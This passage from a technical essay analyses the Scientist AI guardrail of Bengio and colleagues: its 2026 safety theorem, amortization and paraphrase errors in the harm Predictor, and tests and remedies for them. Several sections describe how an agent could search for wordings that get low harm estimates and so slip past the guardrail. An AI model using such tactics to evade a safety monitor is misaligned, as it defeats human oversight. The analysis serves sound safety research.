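One guardrail in the comparison was given the true string, so it had no uncertainty about the theory. There were almost no explosions with it at low thresholds, but they were frequent at a threshold of 0.1. Even perfect harm probabilities therefore gave poor protection when the agent could take up to 25 risks in a row. The agent generally earned less reward with the averaging guardrail than with this one.

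The plausible-set rule rejected almost everything when $\kappa$ was near 0 and almost nothing when it was near 1. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more, and no setting added caution without a drawback.

A further test ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent acted at random and nothing stopped it. In theory, the bound is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true harm probability in a fraction $1 - 1024\kappa$ of cases. That is 49 per cent at $\kappa = 0.0005$, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. For larger values of $\kappa$, the bound held far more often than guaranteed, but it was usually too low for actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions, so a developer who checked only how often the bound held overall would have missed the failures that matter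 most.

The experiment used exact weights, so it shows what the rules do without estimation error but not how they would behave with a trained network. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems. They point out that neural networks lack robustness and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They ask how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's dangerous mistakes, but offer no method for doing so.

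Their list also includes the opposite failure, overcaution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions, so a guardrail that takes the highest prediction could refuse forever. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent, which would reduce overcaution but would not correct a network that underestimates a danger.

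### What the 2026 safety theorem covers

The 2026 theorem instead limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, without limiting the error on any query. A Predictor is dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of harm by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$ compared with a system that never answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, argues that the training method doesn't push the system towards the coordinated dishonesty that serious harm would require.

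To make this precise, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be a limit on the factor by which training can raise the share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

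Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The share after training is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ in each band, and so across all the bands together. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training can multiply that share by 100, the limit is one in 10,000. If training can multiply it by a million, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out, so the theorem is useful only when both numbers are small.

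The mental-health chatbot example is meant to show why $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny, since multiplying 10,000 error probabilities of 0.01 gives $10^{-20000}$. But if one recurring phrase causes all the errors, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01. With three unrelated phrases, the share is one in a million, and with ten it is $10^{-20}$. Since a single chatbot writes all the critical turns, presumably in a recognizable style, a few causes seem more realistic than 10,000.

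Bengio and colleagues correctly reply that the theorem does not assume independence, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is defined as the actual share of Predictors with the whole harmful pattern, whatever causes it. But without assuming independence, they can no longer use the calculation that made $R_{\text{shell}}$ look negligible. With one shared cause, the theorem still holds, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 0.01, so the theorem's upper bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at least 1 per cent.

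An appendix gives a geometric argument instead of the multiplication. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. The errors are dangerous only if an unusually large part of them falls in the few dimensions that matter for harm, which is extremely rare when there are very many dimensions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

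The strength of the argument depends on how many dimensions can vary independently. In the simplest version, all directions are equally likely. Suppose 1 per cent of the dimensions matter for harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if 2 per cent of its squared error falls in them. With a million dimensions, the appendix's formula gives an upper limit of about $10^{-850}$ on the share of Predictors that are dangerous. With 100 dimensions and the same percentages, the limit is 0.82.

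A Predictor answers far more than 100 queries, but it answers them with one shared network, so it can't vary each answer separately. Misreading one common phrase changes thousands of answers together. Bengio and colleagues concede that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions that many Predictors share at the same loss. Whether wording errors line up this way is an empirical question, and they report no measurements of it.

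Some harms do not require coordinated errors. With the chatbot's numbers, 10,000 critical queries and an error probability of 0.01 for each, a Predictor would make about 100 dangerous errors on average, and the chance of making none would be about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. These numbers are reassuring if harm requires all 10,000 errors, but worrying if a single error can cause it, such as approving a software update that blacks out a hospital. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require coordinated errors, so it does not cover uncoordinated mistakes or misuse by people.

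Several premises remain unproved even within that scope. Bengio and colleagues give a structural argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but say that nobody has yet formally established this for a specific scenario. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not directly favour dangerous ones. They acknowledge that accidental correlations could still raise the share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the exact posterior, used with the same guardrail, would keep the whole deployment below $A_{\text{safe}}$.

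The argument about training also doesn't account for an agent that searches for errors. Training may give errors no common purpose, but an agent that tries many wordings and keeps the ones that pass can exploit scattered errors without any coordination by the Predictor. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial queries, but Bengio and colleagues expect the design to be partly robust to them, because it would record an agent's text as something the agent wrote, not as fact or as an instruction to obey. That should keep the Predictor from treating a reassuring description as true just because the agent wrote it, but the network would still have to estimate the harm from the words the agent chose.

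## Tests and remedies

When an agent searches for wordings that happen to get low harm estimates, it exploits errors that differ from one wording to the next. To measure these errors, researchers must compare a trained network's answers with the correct ones. A program can compute the correct answers for a small enough artificial world, but not for a real hospital.

### An experiment with exact answers

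Suppose the world has ten yes-or-no facts about how a hospital's equipment is connected, such as whether the update restarts the power controller. That makes 1,024 theories, few enough for a program to calculate the exact posterior after any set of records. Queries use an artificial language with several words for each device, defined as synonyms. A program writes each query in eight wordings and picks one at random, so the choice of words is not evidence about anyone's intentions. Equivalent queries then have exactly the same posterior probability of harm.

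The experimenters decide how often each wording occurs in training, so one might appear in half the queries and another only once in 10,000. They can also leave some combinations out of training, for example by never using the rare word for "controller" in a query about generators. If the network handles those combinations correctly, it has learned what the word means and hasn't just memorized sentences.

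The network reads a query and outputs a distribution over theories, and the system samples from that distribution to estimate the probability of harm. To locate an error, the experimenters compute this probability in four ways.

| Weights on the theories | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 theories sampled from the network's distribution | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| network's distribution, summed over all 1,024 theories | 0.025 | 0.007 |
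| best distribution found by separate optimization | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| exact posterior | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Writing $Q_{100}$, $Q$, $Q^*$ and $P_n$ for the four values in order, the total error splits into

$$Q_{100} - P_n = \underbrace{(Q_{100} - Q)}_{\text{Monte Carlo}} + \underbrace{(Q - Q^*)}_{\text{amortization}} + \underbrace{(Q^* - P_n)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

For wording B, the parts are 0.003, −0.019 and −0.002, which add up to −0.018. The approximation part arises because the separate optimization is limited to the same family of distributions as the network. For example, a network that outputs one probability for each of the ten facts can't represent that two of them tend to be true together.

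The separate optimization works towards the posterior and never uses the words of the query, so it gives 0.026 for both wordings. The whole difference between 0.025 and 0.007 therefore comes from amortization. (The gaps that Cremer and colleagues defined are divergences and can't be negative. Errors in a harm probability can have either sign and can cancel, so the experimenters should record both.)

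A Predictor that outputs the harm probability directly has no approximation gap, because it can output any number between 0 and 1. Its error may still come from too small a network, too little training or an unlucky initialization. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to vary the network size and training time and repeat each run with several random seeds. Margossian and Blei found that on some problems the results of amortized inference depended much more on the seed than those of separate optimization.

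Nobody appears to have published the whole experiment, but several groups have compared networks with exact answers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes four such tests, which it calls Bayesian wind tunnels. In one, the network is given some pairs from a hidden one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and has to predict the output for a new input. The exact answer gives equal probability to every output not yet used. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ matchings and the network trained on 100,000, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) came within 0.0008 nats of the exact distribution on average. The error of a simpler type of network of similar size was orders of magnitude larger.

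This shows that a trained network can come very close to a posterior, but 0.0008 nats is an average. An estimate of 0.00999 instead of 0.028 gives an error of about 0.01 nats. If one query in twelve had that error and the others had none, the average would be about the same.

Other comparisons support the result for averages. *Universal priors* (2026) finds a pretrained transformer very close to the true Bayesian estimator in cases where that estimator is easy to compute. Hülskamp and colleagues had a near-exact reference for more realistic tables of data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tests a transformer in pairs of conditions that share the same histories and random numbers wherever possible. This design would also suit a comparison of two wordings, because luck in drawing the test cases would affect both equally. But none of these comparisons includes paraphrases of a query.

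### Tests that need no exact answers

If a network's answer to a query is already the best in its family, further optimization on that query can't improve it. Shu, Bui and colleagues used this check while training image models in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019). They started from the encoder's output for an image and took nine optimization steps for that image alone. On handwritten characters, the steps barely raised the evidence lower bound after an early phase of training. On house numbers and clothing, the steps raised the bound by larger amounts as training went on, so the amortization gap was a much bigger problem for those images.

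For a guardrail, it is better to watch the harm estimate than the bound. In the hospital example, a network that drops the dangerous theory loses only 0.030 nats on the bound, which a developer could easily overlook. If the optimizer recovered the theory, the harm estimate would jump from 0.001 to 0.028. However, the optimizer usually computes its next step from theories sampled from the current distribution. If that distribution leaves out the dangerous theory, the estimate may stay at 0.001 however long the optimizer runs.

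In the 2026 design, a developer could instead let the Explainer propose more statements and see whether the Predictor's answer changes. Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the Explainer's samples to check whether factual statements are central to them. The developer could also inspect the samples to check whether the Explainer proposes the power controller under every wording.

Developers can test for wording-dependent estimates with minimal pairs, which are queries that differ in one respect. A query about a fact and a query about whether someone claimed it should often get different probabilities. Two paraphrases should get the same probability, apart from any difference their meanings justify. If the system samples, the developer also has to ask each query more than once. Suppose the sampler chooses between two theories and gives the dangerous one a weight of 0.03 under one wording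 and 0.01 under the other. If the dangerous theory's harm probability is 0.9 higher than the other theory's, the average estimates differ by 0.018. This difference is only about one standard deviation of its sampling noise with 100 draws per wording, but about ten with 10,000.

Simulation-based calibration tests the network on cases whose true theory is known. A program draws a theory from the prior, uses it to simulate records, and gives the records to the network. It then draws 99 theories from the network's posterior and ranks all 100 theories by a numerical property, such as predicted harm. If the posterior is exact, the true theory and the draws come from the same distribution, so the true theory is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. If it ranks near the top and bottom too often across repeated runs, the network is overconfident.

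An inaccurate network can pass a check for uniform ranks. For example, a network that ignores the records and always returns the prior gets uniform ranks, because the true theory was also drawn from the prior.

Averaging across wordings can similarly hide an error that occurs under only one of them. Suppose harm follows 2.8 per cent of simulated queries under every wording. The Predictor estimates 0.028 except under one wording, used in 1 per cent of cases, where it estimates 0.004. Its average estimate is 0.02776, and it would take about two million simulated cases to distinguish that from the true rate. Testing the bad wording separately would reveal the error much sooner, because in 1,000 cases the Predictor's estimate would imply four harms and about 28 would occur. Developers should therefore calibrate the Predictor separately for each wording, but they can do this only for wordings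 they have thought of.

In the 2025 design, the world model could supply the simulated cases. A good result would then show only that the inference machine agrees with the world model, which might itself give the dangerous theory the wrong weight.

Developers can also train several networks independently and compare their answers. Let $\bar q$ be the average of the answers $q_1, \ldots, q_K$, and let $p$ be the correct distribution. Hülskamp and colleagues use the identity

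$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_k) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \bar q) + \text{gain from averaging}.$$

The gain is zero only if the networks agree, and developers can estimate it from simulated data without knowing $p$. The remaining term is the error that the networks share. Developers can't measure this shared error without a reference, so close agreement between networks doesn't show that it is small.

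In their experiments, disagreement grew on datasets unlike the training data, which makes it a plausible warning sign for unfamiliar queries.

### Improving the answer to one query

The optimization that reveals an amortization gap can also reduce it. The system treats the network's output as a first guess and improves it for each query. If the optimizer finds the best distribution for each wording, the amortization error disappears and both wordings produce the same distribution. This requires a score that doesn't depend on wording, which rules out a language model's string probability.

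Shu and colleagues compared refinement with importance weighting, which averages over several samples and corrects for how likely the network was to draw each one. Their own method reuses the samples from every refinement step in a weighted average. The table shows each method's average log-likelihood on test images. Higher values are better.

| Images | Neither | Importance weighting | Refinement | Both |
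|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | −89.83 | −89.02 | −89.65 | −88.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −2202.90 | −2148.67 | −2074.43 | −2059.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | −1733.86 | −1705.28 | −1710.15 | −1699.44 |

Refinement helped most on house numbers, where the network's first guesses left the most room for improvement. However, the decoders were also trained with these methods, so the gains reflect changes to the whole model and don't measure how much refinement would correct a single answer. The added computation is easier to judge, since nine refinement steps require nine gradient calculations, one after another, before the guardrail can approve an action.

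A more drastic refinement changes the network itself. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, adapted networks to new datasets as they arrived. Training on the newest dataset alone could make the network perform worse on earlier ones. They reduced this problem by replaying a few stored observations or by penalizing changes to parameters that were important for earlier datasets. Across three case studies, these methods brought the posteriors closer to MCMC than simulation-based training alone did.

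A guardrail retrained on one hospital's vocabulary could get worse on another's. Permanent updates would also conflict with the 2026 design, in which the Predictor keeps no record of earlier queries, and would let agents influence the network through their queries. The system could avoid both problems by refining a temporary copy of the network and discarding it after answering.

Importance weighting is faster because the system can draw and weight all its samples in parallel. It works if the network's distribution roughly covers the correct posterior. Ko and Domke got mixed results with it, and Mishra and colleagues note that it often fails when the network's posterior is far from the correct one.

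The usual check on importance weighting is the effective sample size, which drops when a few samples carry most of the weight. In the hospital example, suppose the network draws the dangerous theory 0.3 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. If the draws include the theory in that proportion, the effective sample size is about 80 per cent of the actual number. But in 74 per cent of runs, 100 draws miss the theory entirely. Every sample then has the same weight, so the check gives its best result, 100 per cent, even though the estimate is 0.001 and leaves out the danger.

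### Shared samples and standard wording

The system can pool samples across equivalent queries instead of correcting each answer separately. Suppose the sampler draws the dangerous theory 3 per cent of the time under wording A and 0.3 per cent under wording B. With 100 draws under each wording, it has about a 5 per cent chance of missing the theory under A and a 74 per cent chance under B. If the system pools the draws, the chance of missing the theory falls to about 3.5 per cent, because both sets would have to miss it.

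The pooled draws need new weights. The dangerous theory makes up 1.65 per cent of them on average, so each occurrence should count $0.03/0.0165 \approx 1.8$ times. With these weights, the system can answer under both wordings from the same pool.

The Explainer's statements can also be pooled across wordings. In the earlier example, it mentioned the controller in 90 per cent of samples under one wording and 20 per cent under the other. If the samples are independent, five samples from the second wording alone will all omit the controller 33 per cent of the time. Five samples from each wording, given to the Predictor together, will all omit it about three times in a million, but the Predictor then has to handle a longer list of statements. There seem to be no published measurements of how well pooling works for paraphrases.

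Pooling also makes comparing the wordings less informative, because estimates that use the same theories tend to agree even when the pool lacks an important one. Developers should therefore keep a separate set of draws for each wording when testing.

Rewriting every query in a standard form removes the disagreement altogether. If a function $f$ turns both $x$ and $x'$ into the same text, the Predictor receives identical inputs, so

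$$Q(H \mid f(x)) = Q(H \mid f(x')).$$

Developers can have the system rewrite each query in a form that is common in training, which should make the estimate more accurate. This adds only one step before the Predictor runs. But if a language model does the rewriting, its own errors may depend on the wording. If it drops a detail such as "without testing it" from some phrasings, an agent can search for those phrasings.

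The rewriting can also remove evidence, such as a euphemism that saboteurs favour. The system could avoid this by keeping the original text as a record of what the contractor wrote and adding the standard description of the action. But the original wording could then influence the estimate again, partly as evidence and partly through error. Developers could use a second model to check whether the original and rewritten versions imply each other, as Faghih and colleagues did for their paraphrases.

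### Training for consistency

The most direct way to train for consistency is to show the network several wordings of the same query and penalize it for giving different answers. Developers have to combine this penalty with a loss that rewards accuracy, because a network that always outputs 0.001 avoids the penalty.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tested a version of this on language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question taken from four multiple-choice tests. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both paraphrases, each with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the 10,274 questions that Llama answered correctly in every order for one or two of the versions but not for all three. Choi then trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that they would choose the same option for both wordings before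 answering.

To measure consistency, Choi took the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three versions of each question and averaged it over questions. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of this average. The table converts the score back into percentage points, so lower values are better.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
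|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The spread fell in five of the six cases, but consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell by 5.3 points even as its spread fell, and Mistral became more accurate in mathematics but slightly less consistent.

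Llama's improvement is probably exaggerated. Choi selected questions on which the untrained Llama was inconsistent, and some of that inconsistency was presumably accidental, so almost any change to the model would make it look steadier on those questions. The selection didn't favour the other two models, and their spreads on general knowledge fell by only 12 and 5 per cent. Using a larger model helped more than the training did, since Llama 3.1 70B had a spread of 10.7 points on general knowledge without the training.

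A Bayesian system can use a stronger form of consistency, which relates the network's answer to the prior and the data. For any theory, the score $R(\tau) = P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D_n)$ divided by the exact posterior weight gives the same total. If the network's weights $q(\tau)$ are wrong, the ratio varies from theory to theory. Mishra and colleagues penalize that variation:

$$\operatorname{Var}_\tau\bigl[\ln R(\tau) - \ln q(\tau)\bigr].$$

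Developers can compute this loss without knowing the correct answer, so they can apply it to real, unlabelled cases. For a guardrail, those could include maintenance requests in unusual wording. When the likelihood is known, only the exact posterior brings the loss to zero, so the loss doesn't conflict with ordinary training.

The results on numerical problems were very good. In the first experiment, even four unlabelled observations clearly improved the posteriors. In the study of air passengers, the researchers applied the loss to data from eight of the 15 countries, and the network then agreed closely with Stan for all but one country. On 1,000 simulated nerve-cell datasets from outside the training range, the loss reduced the bias of the predictions in almost every case. With 100 hidden numbers instead of ten, it still helped considerably, but the posteriors were no longer nearly perfect.

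Two problems limit how much this would help a Scientist AI. The first is the choice of theories used to compute the variance. Mishra and colleagues sample theories from the network's current posterior, because they expect the largest errors where it puts most of its weight. A theory with almost no weight is then rarely sampled and adds little to the loss. The table shows the loss in the two-theory example, where the correct weight of the dangerous theory is 0.03.

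| Network's weight for the dangerous theory | Loss, theories weighted by the network | Loss, theories weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.012 | 2.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 27 |

If theories in the loss keep the network's own weights, the loss almost vanishes as the weight on dangerous theories approaches zero. Equal weights avoid this, but there are so many possible theories that nearly all of an equally weighted sample would be nonsense. The developers would need another way to propose dangerous theories, such as a sampler that searches for predictions of harm.

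The other problem is that the loss needs the correct likelihood. If the system learns both the likelihood and the posterior, a wrong pair can satisfy Bayes' rule perfectly. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, the posterior equals the prior and the likelihood is constant, as if the data contained no information. In practice, the loss still helped when they combined it with ordinary training of both networks, but the errors were larger than with a known likelihood. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal may face this problem because its inference network may have to estimate the likelihoods.

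### Combining several wordings

If some inconsistency remains, a guardrail can submit several wordings of the same query about an action and combine the harm estimates. Suppose five equivalent queries get estimates of 0.028, 0.024, 0.004, 0.031 and 0.019. With a threshold of 0.01, a guardrail that used either the mean (0.021) or the maximum (0.031) would block the action, while one that used only the 0.004 estimate would allow it.

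The identity for averages over networks also applies to one network's answers under several wordings. If the correct probability is 0.028, the five estimates have an average divergence of 0.0066 nats, and their mean has a divergence of 0.0010. The mean's divergence is never higher than the average divergence of the estimates, although three of the five estimates here have a lower divergence than the mean.

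But low estimates can pull the mean below the threshold even when a high one is correct. If four wordings give 0.004 and the fifth gives 0.031, the mean is 0.0094 and the guardrail allows the action. Using the maximum would block it, but would also let a single overestimate block a harmless action. If each wording of a harmless action has an independent 2 per cent chance of an estimate above the threshold, five wordings block it 10 per cent of the time and fifty wordings 64 per cent.

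A third rule is to abstain when some estimates are above the threshold and others are below it, as in the example. A difference in size alone isn't a sensible reason to abstain, because 0.0001 and 0.001 differ by a factor of ten but are both safely below the threshold. If abstaining means that the action doesn't go ahead, this rule allows exactly the same actions as using the maximum, because both require every estimate to be below the threshold. Abstention is still useful because the system can send such cases to a person or use more computation on them.

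The 2026 rule compares the risks of releasing and withholding an answer. To apply it, the guardrail should calculate the change in log-odds separately for each wording and then take the largest. Suppose one wording gives harm probabilities of 0.0010 with release and 0.0008 without, and another gives 0.0005 and 0.0004. The change is 0.22 for both wordings. Combining the highest risk of release with the lowest risk of withholding would give 0.92, although neither wording produces a change that large.

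All of these rules multiply the computation needed for an answer by the number of wordings. The guardrail also has to write the rewordings itself, since an agent could supply five versions that all contain the same misleading phrase. Combining separately trained networks takes even more computation, but they may make different mistakes about a phrase that any one of them misjudges. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size networks, each for 27.5 per cent of the usual number of steps, or 2.2 times the usual training in total. The average of the eight did better than its typical member on all 51 datasets in one collection.

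If the estimates for every wording miss the same harmful theory, none of these rules helps. In the two-theory example, all five estimates would be 0.001, so the mean and the maximum would be too, there would be no disagreement, and the guardrail would allow an action whose correct harm probability is 0.028.

Consistency is therefore necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.027, as the lowest and highest of the five did, at least one must be off by 0.0135 or more, but if they agree, their error could still be any size. The small artificial world would let researchers measure how often agreement is misleading. They could leave one hazard out of most of the training queries, collect the test queries for which all eight wordings get estimates below the threshold, and count how many have an exact harm probability above it.
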